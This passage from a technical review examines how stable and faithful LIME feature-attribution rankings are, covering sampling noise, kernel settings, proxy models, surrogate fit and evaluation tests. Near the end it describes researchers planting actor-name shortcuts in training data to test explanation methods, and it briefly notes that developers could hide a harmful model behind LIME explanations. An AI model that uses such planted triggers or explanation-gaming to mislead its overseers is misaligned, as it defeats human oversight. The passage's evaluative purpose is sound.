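A LIME weight calculated from one model's outputs may not apply to another model. Suppose a prompt includes the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and asks for the capital. A large model trained on this fact would give the answer without the sentence. A small model may need the sentence, so removing it would lower that model's score for the answer. Using the small model's weight to explain the large model's answer would then overstate the sentence's effect.

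This objection applies most directly to RoPE-LIME, where Qwen-8B supplies every score in the regression. Picov and Goru reply that their results show good attribution on short questions without repeated queries to a closed model. However, their evidence is agreement with human labels, which can't establish that the two models rely on the same input words. *AttriBoT* (2024), which uses smaller models to approximate leave-one-out, made a more relevant comparison. It checked the smaller models' attributions against those of the model being explained and found that they became less faithful as the proxy got smaller.

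Liu and colleagues let the explained model determine the final weights because they accept that explanations taken entirely from a proxy risk being unfaithful. Their experiment doesn't measure how large that risk is. The proxy-only baseline spread its 10,000 altered documents over every word, so it may have scored zero because they were spread too thinly rather than because the models disagreed. A better comparison would fit weights for both models within the same short passage.

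ProxySPEX uses a different kind of proxy, trees trained on the explained model's responses to altered inputs, so users can check the trees' predictions against that model on new masks. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the interactions may be misleading when those predictions are poor. ESCI also learns from the explained model, but mostly from its ordinary responses. It learns which sentences tend to go together, which may differ from what happens when one is missing. Training can include occasional queries with some sentences removed to reduce this gap.

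One can check any proxy explanation directly by removing the highest-ranked sentences from the prompt, querying the explained model again, and comparing the change in its answer with the change after removing the same number of random sentences. This takes a few queries per prompt instead of hundreds, and it would have tested RoPE-LIME's main assumption.

### From one answer to a dataset

None of these studies uses SP-LIME's importance score for generated text. They explain one answer at a time, and when they average over a dataset, they average the quality of the explanations, not the weights of recurring components. Madsen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most interpretability methods applied to models that classify text. The published SP-LIME rankings of linguistic groups still explain models that output numbers.

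The first obstacle is that the components rarely recur. The third sentence of one prompt is unrelated to the third sentence of another, so they shouldn't share a column in the explanation matrix. The parts of a fixed prompt template would work better as columns. A company could use the same four groups in every prompt, such as the instructions, the worked examples, the retrieved documents and the user's question, and compare their total weights.

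The target score would also need a common scale across answers. Suppose removing the documents lowers the log-probability of a 100-token answer by 0.1 per token, and removing the instructions lowers that of a five-token answer by 1 per token. The documents rank first if the effects are summed over tokens (10 against 5), but the instructions rank first if they are averaged (0.1 against 1). Within a single answer, summing and averaging give the same order because the length is fixed. RoPE-LIME avoids this problem because its scores add up to one for every prompt, but this gives a prompt whose answer hardly changes as much influence as one whose answer depends heavily on its contents.

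Butler and colleagues produced one kind of dataset-level explanation without combining local ones. They switched off random subsets of the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (parts of the network that pass information between tokens) and used the model's accuracy on a set of history questions as the target score. The same approach would work for template parts if each part were removed from every prompt at once and one surrogate were fitted to the average score. With ordinary least squares and the same masks and proximity weights for every prompt, the surrogate's coefficients would equal the averages of the prompts' signed weights. Positive and negative effects would therefore cancel, whereas SP-LIME adds their absolute values.

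## Why rankings change between runs and settings

Two researchers can run LIME on the same post and classifier and get different rankings. Random sampling causes some of the disagreement, and extra queries can reduce that part or, when there are few components, remove it. Extra queries can also average out variation in the model's answers to the same prompt. The settings, differences between trained copies of a model, and the choice of texts also change rankings, and querying the same model more often about the same texts doesn't help with these.

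### Sampling noise

LIME draws new masks on every run, so each run fits its regression to different data. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one prediction of a random forest 100 times, using tabular breast-cancer data. Each run used 1,000 altered inputs and listed five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and the order in which the Lasso selected them varied. Using the same random seed for every run would have produced 100 identical lists, but another seed could have produced a different list.

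Two components are more likely to swap ranks between runs when their weights are close. Suppose two words would get weights of 0.10 and 0.09 with unlimited sampling, and their estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.01. The word with the smaller weight would then rank higher in about 24% of runs. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of altered texts, so using four times as many texts would reduce this to 8%, and sixteen times as many would reduce it to 0.2%.

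Explaining more texts doesn't remove the noise from SP-LIME's importance score, because the score adds up absolute values. If a component has no effect and its weight has a standard error of 0.02, its absolute weight still averages about 0.016 per text. A component with the same standard error and a true weight of 0.016 in every text would average about 0.021. The component with no effect would seem to have about three-quarters of the second component's effect, however many texts the study included.

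#### How many altered texts are enough?

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that all the weights together come within a distance ε of their limits, with probability at least 1 − η, if the number of altered texts n is at least a constant times

max{ M² · d⁹ · e^(10/ν²), M · d⁵ · e^(5/ν²) } · log(8d/η) / ε²

Here d is the number of distinct words, ν is the kernel width on the cosine scale, and M is the largest absolute value the target score can take (1 for a probability). Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies d⁹ by 512. At the default width of 0.25, the exponent 10/ν² is 160, and e^(10/ν²) is about 3 × 10⁶⁹. Halving the width raises the exponent to 640. For a post with 30 distinct words at the default width, d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) is about 6 × 10⁸².

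In practice, LIME needs fewer altered texts than this, because the formula is an upper bound that has to hold for every model with bounded output. The default 5,000 were enough for the restaurant review described earlier. The bound is more useful as a guide to what makes sampling harder. Longer texts have more coefficients to estimate, and a narrower kernel gives significant weight to fewer altered texts.

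In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) used LIME on a convolutional network that classifies cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default 5,000 altered texts, explanations of the same report changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, they judged 50,000 to be close to the minimum for repeatable results. Using that many raised the time per report from seconds to minutes. A thousand explanations would have taken roughly 80 hours, compared with 50 minutes for a gradient-based method, so they used the gradient-based method for their main analysis of about 13,000 reports.

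### Running every mask

A researcher who uses feature groups can avoid sampling noise by querying the explained model on every mask. There are 16 masks for four groups, 256 for eight and 4,096 for 12, all fewer than the text software's default of 5,000 altered texts. For a thousand posts and eight groups, this takes 256,000 queries instead of five million. If the explained model always gives the same output for the same input, every run then produces the same weights.

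The researcher still has to decide how much each mask counts. LIME's text software draws a given mask that removes s of d groups with probability 1 / (d · C(d, s)), where C(d, s) is the number of masks that remove s groups. With eight groups, the probability is 1/64 for removing one given group, 1/560 for a given set of four, and 1/8 for removing all eight. If the researcher multiplies each mask's proximity weight by this probability, the fit gives the group weights that ordinary LIME approaches as the number of samples grows, apart from the effect of the small ridge penalty. Counting every mask once is simpler and just as repeatable, but it generally gives different group weights.

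Evaluating every mask is impractical for individual words, because even a short text has too many masks. Researchers have instead tried to sample more efficiently or to measure the remaining noise.

### Sampling more efficiently

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) trace much of LIME's instability on images to tiny proximity weights. LIME's image routine keeps or removes each region with equal probability, and its default kernel width is 0.25. If an image has 20 regions, a mask that removes half of them gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and one that removes a single region gets about 10⁻⁷. Only about one mask in 50,000 removes fewer than two regions. The data therefore have almost no influence on the regression, and the ridge penalty pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

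GLIME is meant to reduce variation between runs by building LIME's kernel into the sampling. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each region with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and gives all samples equal weight. It converges to the same explanation as LIME but needs far fewer samples. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random changes to the input instead of removing regions.

Tan and colleagues explained 100 photographs with ten random seeds each. They compared the 20 highest-ranked regions using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of regions in both lists by the number in either. At the default width, LIME's index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 altered images, while both versions of GLIME were stable with 200 to 400.

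The result for GLIME-Binomial at this width is less impressive than it looks because, by the published formula, the method removes a given region only about once in 8.9 million draws. Nearly all the samples would therefore be copies of the original photograph. A regression can't estimate a region's effect from identical copies, so the ranking could be stable only because tied regions come out in the same order every time. Wider kernels provide a better test. At a width of 0.5, GLIME-Binomial's index was 0.77 with 1,024 samples, and it still needed fewer samples than LIME for the same stability.

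GLIME was also more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, especially with narrow kernels. LIME's instability should be milder with the default settings of its text software, which give a weight of 0.50 to a text that has lost half its words.

### Error bars for LIME weights

BayesLIME, a different method from the BayLIME mentioned earlier, reports an interval showing how uncertain each weight is. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) calculate these intervals with Bayesian regression, treating the surrogate's errors as random. In one of their examples, the intervals overlapped when they used 100 altered inputs, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. When they used 2,000, one feature clearly ranked first.

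The method also estimates how many more altered inputs are needed:

G = 4s² / [ π̄ · (W/z)² ] − S

Here S is the number of altered inputs already used, s² is the surrogate's average weighted squared error on them, π̄ is their average proximity weight, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the margin on either side of the component's weight. If s² is 0.01, π̄ is 0.5 and S is 200, a margin of 0.02 requires about 570 more altered inputs, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 2,870. The derivation assumes that each component is present in half of the masks.

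In tests on tables and images, the Bayesian explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP. This gain probably comes from BayesLIME's option to query the model on the inputs where the surrogate is least certain, which made sampling up to twice as fast. The intervals can't explain the gain, because BayesLIME's central estimates equal LIME's weights when both use the same altered inputs.

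BayesLIME's intervals may also be too narrow. In a comparison in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023), they contained the true value no more than 80% of the time unless they were impractically wide. BayesLIME is designed to query the model freely, but the test prevented this, so the intervals may do better in normal use. If a researcher has already run every mask, a rerun would change nothing, and the intervals' remaining width would reflect how badly a straight-line surrogate fits the model.

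S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, tests the selection of features instead. Each time the Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two best candidates and tests whether a new sample would probably put them in the same order. If not, it draws more altered inputs and starts again. The new sample size is

n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

where Z_α is the cut-off for the chosen significance level and Z_p is the value the test produced. With 1,000 altered inputs, a p-value of 0.2 and a significance level of 0.05, S-LIME would increase the sample to about 3,800. Two equally important features could keep it running forever, so users set a maximum.

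S-LIME is less useful for feature groups. It stabilises the order in which the Lasso selects features, which can differ from the order of their final weights. Also, a study that keeps all eight groups has no selection step to stabilise.

### Settings

An explanation that is the same in every run at one kernel width can change at another. In an experiment by Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1, suggesting that it counted against the prediction. At widths above 0.2, including the default of 0.25, its weight was positive, suggesting the opposite.

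Suppose a word lowers the target score by 0.1 when another word is present and raises it by 0.2 when the other word is absent. A very narrow kernel counts only texts close to the original, where the other word is present, so the first word gets a weight of −0.1. If all masks count equally, its weight is the average of the two effects, 0.05. The order of components can change in the same way, as it did for "completely" and "tonight" in the earlier three-word post.

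The kernel width is hard to choose because a very narrow kernel can let a linear surrogate fit the few masks that count almost perfectly, while a wide one makes the weights more stable. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable explanation that still fits the model well enough, but someone has to decide how close a fit is enough. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that a model may be nearly linear around one input and strongly curved around another, so a single width may not suit a whole dataset. If each text had its own width, however, SP-LIME would add up weights that measure different things. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) adds that the width is especially hard to tune when there are many features.

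A practical check is to repeat the ranking at several kernel widths. If emotion features come first at every width, the choice among those widths doesn't affect that result. The baseline needs the same check. Tan and colleagues compared LIME explanations made with six baselines for missing image regions and found that pairs of explanations had the same top region less than 70% of the time.

### Explained models that vary

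#### Different answers to the same prompt

If the target score depends on a newly generated answer, it can change each time the model receives the same prompt, so the weights can vary between runs even when every mask is used. Suppose each mask's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 between answers. With eight groups and one answer for each of the 256 masks, counted equally, each weight has a standard error of about 0.013. With four groups and 16 masks, the standard error is 0.05 because there are fewer answers to average. The researcher would need 16 answers per mask to bring it back to 0.013.

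Keeping one response fixed prevents random word choices from affecting the attribution step. When a model answers at random, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) generates 500 responses, keeps the most frequent one, and then only calculates the probabilities of its tokens. The resulting scores explain only that response, and a less common one might depend on other parts of the prompt.

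The effect of randomly sampling a model's answers depends on what a study measures. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) suppressed selected words in questions and measured the model's accuracy. It repeated the test five times with randomly sampled answers, keeping the suppressed words the same. Accuracy mostly varied by no more than 2 percentage points, and the four methods stayed in the same order except where the differences between them were that small. These accuracies are averages over about 300 questions, which are steadier than the score for one prompt. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) varied the random seed and the settings that control how a model picks words. The quality scores of its own method changed by less than 1%, while those of methods that remove words, use gradients or compare similarity changed markedly.

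#### Different copies of the same model

Training also involves chance. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model for each task. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the order of the training texts, the neurons temporarily switched off during training, and the starting values of the final layer. They compared copies with equivalent accuracy, using texts that all the copies labelled the same way. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network without sampling, so any differences between explanations came from the models.

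Loncour and colleagues measured stability by correlating each copy's explanation with the average explanation of the others. When one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other always contained "James", the correlation was close to 1. When the second class had no name at all, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, although the copies still classified every sentence correctly. On real texts, stability differed between a task with scientific abstracts and one with news articles. They attribute this difference to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary.

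LIME would probably show similar differences, and a better version of LIME shouldn't remove them, because the copies may use different words. A ranking from one copy describes that copy and may not hold for the others. Kerz and colleagues dealt with this by averaging their importance scores over 100 trained networks. The average describes the training procedure better than any single network does, but readers also need the spread of the scores to know whether the groups ranked in the same order in each network.

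### Measuring stability

Researchers usually measure stability by running LIME several times and comparing the results. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two scores. The Variables Stability Index measures whether repeated runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a feature's coefficient stays about the same. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) calculates the Spearman rank correlation between every pair of runs and reports the average.

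These measures suit long lists of words better than a handful of groups. If the surrogate keeps all eight groups, every run selects the same ones, so the Variables Stability Index and the Jaccard index are always at their maximum. The Spearman correlation does respond to changes in order, but swapping the first two of eight groups gives the same value, 0.976, as swapping the last two. A study whose main claim concerns the top group should report how often that group came first.

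Whether an explanation counts as stable can also depend on the similarity measure. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) examined attacks that slightly edit a text to change its LIME explanation. Some measures, including the Jaccard index and Kendall's rank correlation, were so sensitive that LIME's ordinary sampling noise could be mistaken for a successful attack. Rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a list, was better balanced, but users have to choose how much more.

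#### Recent results for language models

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured how often the top-ranked word changed after edits such as typos, deleted words and paraphrases. On 180 SST-2 cases classified by BERT, the top word changed 74% of the time with LIME and 59% with leave-one-out. Unlike LIME, leave-one-out uses no random masks, so sampling noise may explain part of the difference. Rerunning LIME on the unedited sentences would have shown how large that part was.

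The larger part of the study used only leave-one-out. On average across three datasets, the top word changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa but in 12.5% for four text-generating Qwen and Llama models. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, it changed in 8.3% of cases. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues considered only cases where the predicted label stayed the same.

Ties could account for some of the larger models' advantage. If a model remains almost certain of its label whichever word is removed, all the words score close to zero, and the study breaks exact ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word. The results are encouraging, but they don't establish that LIME is equally stable on large models.

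### Testing the order of a ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide a test of how far down a ranking the order can be trusted:

1. Sort the components by score, using absolute values if the sign doesn't matter, and estimate the variance of each score.
2. Test whether the top component's true score is higher than that of every component below it.
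3. If all these comparisons are significant at level α, repeat the test for the next component. Stop at the first failure.

The test allows for the fact that the top component may have come first partly by luck. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the comparison reduces to checking whether

(φ₁ − φ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) > Z

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two scores, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard errors, and Z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. Suppose two words have weights of 0.25 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.02. The ratio is 1.77, so the test can't confirm which is first. Four times as many altered texts would halve the standard errors and double the ratio to 3.54, which is enough.

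If the procedure verifies K ranks, the probability that all K are in the right order and above all the others is at least 1 − α. A related test checks only whether the right components make up the top K. Both assume that the scores are unbiased, independent and normally distributed, with known variances. LIME weights from one regression aren't independent, because they are estimated from the same altered texts. However, the tests kept errors within the specified rate for KernelSHAP, whose scores aren't independent either. Repeatedly adding samples and retesting until the result is significant makes a false positive more likely. Goldwasser and Hooker offer separate versions of the tests for sampling in stages.

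Their experiments used tabular data, not text. For Shapley values, they ran the tests 50 times on each of 30 inputs from five datasets, and the error rate stayed at or below α for every input. But the procedure could often verify little of the ranking. At α = 0.05 on a credit dataset, it couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. For LIME, they used a stricter version of S-LIME. Its highest error rate was 6% at α = 0.1 and 8% at α = 0.2, but on two of the five datasets it couldn't verify a full top five.

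The guarantee applies to the order that unlimited sampling would produce with the same explained model, baseline, kernel and groups. Running every mask for one text leaves no sampling error to test. A ranking over a dataset still depends on which texts the dataset includes, and the test can account for that. Suppose two groups have average absolute weights of 0.060 and 0.055 over 1,000 randomly chosen posts, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between posts. Assuming the averages are independent, the difference is 2.24 times its standard error, so the order is significant at α = 0.05. With 500 posts, the difference would be 1.58 times its standard error, which is not significant. This kind of test could not have predicted readability's fall from first place to last in the mental-health studies, because those studies differed in more than their texts.

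### What to report

Small omissions can make a ranking impossible to reproduce, as the two readings of Hamming distance in the personality study showed. A study that ranks feature groups should state:

- the explained model, its performance, the number of trained copies, and how the ranking varied between them;
- the features in each group, and whether the researchers standardised them;
- the baseline that replaces an absent group;
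- the target score, including the class it refers to and, for generated text, how the model chose its words and how many answers it gave per mask;
- whether the study ran every mask or, if not, how many it drew and by what rule;
- the distance measure with its units, the kernel formula and its width, and the rankings at a narrower and a wider setting;
- the type of regression, its penalty, and the number of components it kept;
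- the formula that combines the weights, the number and source of the texts, and a standard error for each group's average weight.

When there are few groups, researchers could also publish the target score for every mask. For 1,000 posts and eight groups, the table would have 256,000 scores and needn't include any of the posts' text. Anyone could then refit the surrogates with another kernel and check whether the ranking changes, without access to the explained model.

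## When a stable ranking still misleads

If a study runs every mask and gets the same ranking at several kernel widths, this shows only that the procedure gives consistent results. A linear surrogate can produce the same wrong ranking every time, and a ranking that is correct about the model can still mislead someone who wants to know about the writers.

### Poor local fit

A hypothetical classifier outputs 1 if exactly one of two feature groups, A and B, is present, and 0 otherwise. If all four masks count equally, the average output is 0.5 with A present and 0.5 with A absent, so A's LIME weight is zero. B's weight is zero for the same reason. Yet adding or removing either group always flips the output, whether or not the other group is present.

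A very narrow kernel would give both groups a weight of −1, because removing either one from the full post raises the output from 0 to 1. The surrogate would then predict 2 for the empty post, where the model outputs 0.

With equal weights, R² is zero in this example, so anyone who checks it should notice the poor fit. The problem is easier to miss when the model also has a simple additive effect. Suppose a third group, C, adds 0.5 to the score, and the exactly-one rule for A and B adds only 0.2. The surrogate gives C its correct weight of 0.5 and gives A and B zero. Its R² is 0.86, which many users would accept, although adding or removing either A or B changes the score by 0.2 in every context.

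#### Checking the fit

For words or sentences, the usual check is to draw new masks that played no part in the regression, query the model on them, and calculate

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative R² means the surrogate does worse than predicting the average score every time. With eight feature groups, a researcher can compare the surrogate with the model on all 256 masks. The same 256 scores are enough to fit a second surrogate that adds a term for each of the 28 pairs of groups. If R² rises sharply, the single-group weights leave out important interactions between groups.

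Kang and colleagues ran this kind of check on language models, using 10,000 random masks per text. They explained a DistilBERT classifier's scores for film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to questions from the DROP and HotpotQA datasets. The components were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. The table gives average R² for some of the text lengths they tested. The "equal weights" column shows results for a linear regression that ignores proximity, and the "with pairs" column adds a term for every pair of components, which was practical only for short texts.

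| Text | LIME | Linear, equal weights | With pairs | SPEX | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | 0.48 | – | 0.55 | −0.23 |
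| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | −0.31 |

LIME did reasonably well on short reviews and poorly on questions that require the model to combine facts. Its R² is nearly equal to that of the equal-weights regression, which is fitted to give the best linear approximation on masks of this kind, so the shortfall comes mostly from the linear form and not from LIME's kernel. The first HotpotQA row is the most worrying for rankings of feature groups because it has about as many components as such a ranking, and weights on individual components accounted for 38% of the variation in its scores.

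LIME is designed to fit well only near the original text, while these masks remove about half the components, so the table may not be a fair test of what LIME is designed to do. The results still matter for a study that uses LIME's weights to describe what a group contributes in general, or one whose kernel gives half-empty texts substantial weight.

A poor fit can also lead to choosing the wrong components. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX and the Lasso to choose components whose joint removal would change the model's output most. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than removing the Lasso's. ProxySPEX searches for the best set to remove together, so the result shows that linear weights miss influential combinations, though some individual ranks may still be correct.

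#### Why studies leave it out

LIME's software calculates R² for every explanation, but its standard charts show only the weights. SP-LIME's importance score doesn't use R² either, so weights from a text with an R² of 0.1 are added to the column sums in the same way as weights from a text with an R² of 0.9.

R² also has no agreed threshold. A low R² hardly matters if the score barely changes under any mask, because all the weights are then close to zero. In the three-word post, by contrast, a high R² hid the interaction that decided second place. A useful report would include the spread of R² across texts and whether the ranking changes when poorly fitted texts are left out.

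### When a model switches between rules

Models often use different evidence for different inputs. Suppose a classifier scores a post by its emotion features if its pronoun features are present, and by its sentence-structure features otherwise. The original post contains all three groups, so the classifier scores it only by its emotion features.

| Group | Weight, all masks equal | Weight, very narrow kernel |
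|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sentence structure | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pronouns | 0 | 0 |

With equal weighting, half the masks remove the pronouns and make the classifier switch to its other rule. Sentence structure then ties for first place in the explanation, even though the post's score didn't depend on it.

Amoukou and Brunel tested this problem with numerical models whose formulas they wrote themselves. The simplest adds X₁ and X₂ when X₆ is zero or less, and adds X₃ and X₄ otherwise. The features were independent, so correlation couldn't distort the results. They set aside switching variables such as X₆ and measured what share of the variables active for each input appeared at the top of its explanation. LOCO ("leave out covariates") is a global method that measures how much worse predictions get without a variable. Their own method, R-LOCO, groups inputs for which the same variables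 matter, then applies LOCO within each group.

| Model | LIME | Shapley values | LOCO | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Sums with squares and square roots | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Products of pairs | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Guessing would score 0.40 on the first model and 0.33 on the second, so LIME did only slightly better than chance. It did no better overall than LOCO, which gives every input the same explanation. In the first model, LIME gave each irrelevant variable an average of 12% of its total weight, compared with 2% for R-LOCO.

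The test used the default settings of LIME's software for tables, which draws altered values from the whole range of the data, so about half the altered inputs landed on the other side of the switch. A narrower kernel should help, as it does in the invented example, but the right width is hard to choose. When Amoukou and Brunel halved the kernel width for a random forest trained on German credit data, 20% of the coefficients changed sign.

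They also acknowledge that a true explanation is hard to define outside such simple models. Their standard counts only the variables in the currently active rule. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the switching variable also changed could reasonably give X₃ some credit. But the result is still a serious problem for the usual reading of a LIME weight as a component's contribution to a particular prediction.

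### Groups that change together

LIME removes one group while keeping another even if the two never vary separately in real texts. Suppose a structure feature S and a readability feature R have the same standardised value in every real post. The four rules in the table then make identical predictions for all of these posts. The weights are for a post where both features equal 1, with zero as the baseline.

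| Model's rule | Weight of S | Weight of R | Weight of S and R as one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (S + R) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2S − R | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Tests on real posts cannot distinguish these models, yet LIME ranks the features differently for each one. The differences come entirely from masks that keep one feature and remove the other, a combination that never occurs in real posts. The rule a network learns may depend on its random initial values. Merging the features into one group removes the disagreement, so a researcher with two closely correlated groups can at least check where the merged group ranks.

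One reply is that LIME describes each model correctly. The four rules are different computations and would give different answers on unusual inputs. This defence works for an engineer debugging a classifier, but it is much weaker for a researcher who wants to know whether structure or readability carries information about stress, because the data are not enough to answer that question.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. Agreement requires the attribution scores to predict the effects of a chosen set of interventions, within some tolerance. Validity requires that the altered inputs appeared in the model's training or that the model was explicitly trained to handle them. R² measures only agreement. A surrogate could perfectly predict a classifier's response to every mask and still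 fail on validity, because the classifier was never trained to handle a post whose readability features are all zero.

Training the classifier with random groups switched off would satisfy the second condition, but LIME would then be explaining a different classifier. LIME gives no warning when the condition fails. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), which proposes a standard description for explanation methods, notes that LIME doesn't relate an explanation's quality to the distribution of the training data. Dishonest developers can also exploit LIME's reliance on altered inputs to build a harmful model whose explanations look harmless.

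### Readability and depression

Even a perfectly accurate ranking describes the model, not the people who wrote the texts. In the 2022 mental-health study, readability ranked first for depression. If that ranking is right, changing the readability features changes the network's depression output, but it doesn't follow that depression makes people's writing harder or easier to read.

Suppose the depressed users in a dataset mostly write long personal accounts, while the control users mostly ask short technical questions. A classifier could separate the two groups by readability. LIME would correctly rank readability high, and the ranking would be the same in every run, even if depression had no effect on anyone's style. On a forum where everyone writes personal accounts, the same classifier might fail.

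Ruling this out requires a different kind of study, such as one that compares posts on similar subjects by people of similar age and background, or one that follows the same people before and during an episode of depression. Neither comparison needs LIME. The later study by the same team ranked readability last for depression, so there is not yet a settled finding about the models to explain.

In mental-health screening, researchers have used LIME to find the words that depression classifiers rely on, such as "hopeless" and "alone". In *From Explainability to Action*, Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) argue that knowing these words isn't the same as understanding clinical reasoning, and that a psychiatrist with 15 minutes per patient has little use for a chart of LIME weights. They propose that a large language model combine the weights with clinical guidelines and write a short summary for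 the clinician.

This might make the output easier to use, but it also makes readers more likely to confuse the model with the patient. A paragraph that links "hopeless" to a diagnostic criterion describes reasoning that the classifier never carried out. Kandala and colleagues themselves list hallucination and unfaithful explanations among the risks of language models.

LIME's developers never presented its weights as causes. The explanation of their wolf and husky classifier was valuable because it showed that the classifier relied on snow, which has nothing to do with being a wolf. A screening tool may use a sign that isn't a cause, as long as the association holds wherever people use the tool.

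### The blame problem

Suppose LIME ranks emotion words first, a researcher deletes them, and the stress probability barely moves. LIME may have ranked the wrong words first, but the classifier may also respond erratically to text with missing words, or deletion may be a poor way to test this ranking. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) uses "blame problem" for cases where either the explanation or the model could be at fault for a bad score. The paper sorts the common tests by what they assume. The table's last column gives an example of what else could produce a bad score.

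| Test | Assumption | Other possible cause of a bad score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked features | The output should change a lot | The model behaves oddly on damaged inputs |
| Add slight noise to the input | The explanation should barely change | The model's own behaviour changes sharply |
| Use synthetic data with a known rule | The explanation should match the rule | The model learned a different rule |
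| Randomise the model | The explanation should change | The randomised model kept some of its behaviour |
| Ask people | The explanation should match human reasoning or help people predict the output | The model doesn't reason as people do |
| Explain an interpretable model | The explanation should match the model's known workings | None in the model, since its workings are known |

Akhavan Rahnama considers only the last kind of test free of the blame problem, but warns that it has its own limitations. The 2016 recall test is of this kind.

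The paper's main example is less convincing. An image classifier labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, and LIME highlights the bird's body. After someone deletes the body, the classifier still predicts a kind of bird. According to the paper, this test wrongly counts the classifier's mistake against LIME. But LIME is supposed to explain the classifier, including its mistakes. If the classifier still makes the prediction without the body, the body wasn't necessary for it, and giving the body a large weight needs some justification. It is more reasonable to blame the classifier when the test alters inputs in ways that LIME's own masks did not.

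#### Faults in the test

On some measures, a method can score well for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two recent measures that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Sufficiency measures how well the kept words preserve the model's output, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when high-scoring words are removed instead.

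In a 20-word text with five decisive words, one method might give every word a score of 0.9, so the test keeps 18 words on average. Another might give the decisive words 0.9 and the rest 0.1, so the test keeps six on average. The first method may preserve the output better, even though its scores don't distinguish the decisive words from the rest.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words:

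(1/m) · sum over i of sᵢ^α = π

Here sᵢ is the score of word i, m is the number of words and π is the target share. With π = 0.3, both methods in the example keep six words on average. The first method's scores all fall to 0.3, so it now keeps words at random, while the second method's scores don't change.

They applied the corrected measures to Llama and Mistral models. Their own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on sufficiency. Basu and Chakraborty compared attention and gradient methods on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their verdicts on faithfulness also depended on the test, changing with how they removed words. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to include the word-removal method as well as the model.

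### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid much of the blame problem by planting a false clue in the training data, confirming that the model uses it, and checking whether an explanation finds it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this with actors' names in film reviews. They chose one actor to appear only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, inserted the names into a small fraction of about 25,000 training reviews, and trained GPT-2 to classify sentiment.

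With shortcuts in 0.3% of the training reviews, the model classified 84% of positive test reviews correctly when they contained their original actor, but only 54% when they contained the "bad" one. With shortcuts in 1%, it misclassified every review whose actor pointed to the wrong label. The average effect of the actors' names on the model was therefore known before anyone ran an explanation method.

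Eshuijs and colleagues then took 1,000 positive reviews and inserted either the bad actor's name or a random name. A good explanation should give the bad actor's name a larger absolute score. They compared LIME with Integrated Gradients and with their own method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which traces the contributions of individual attention heads.

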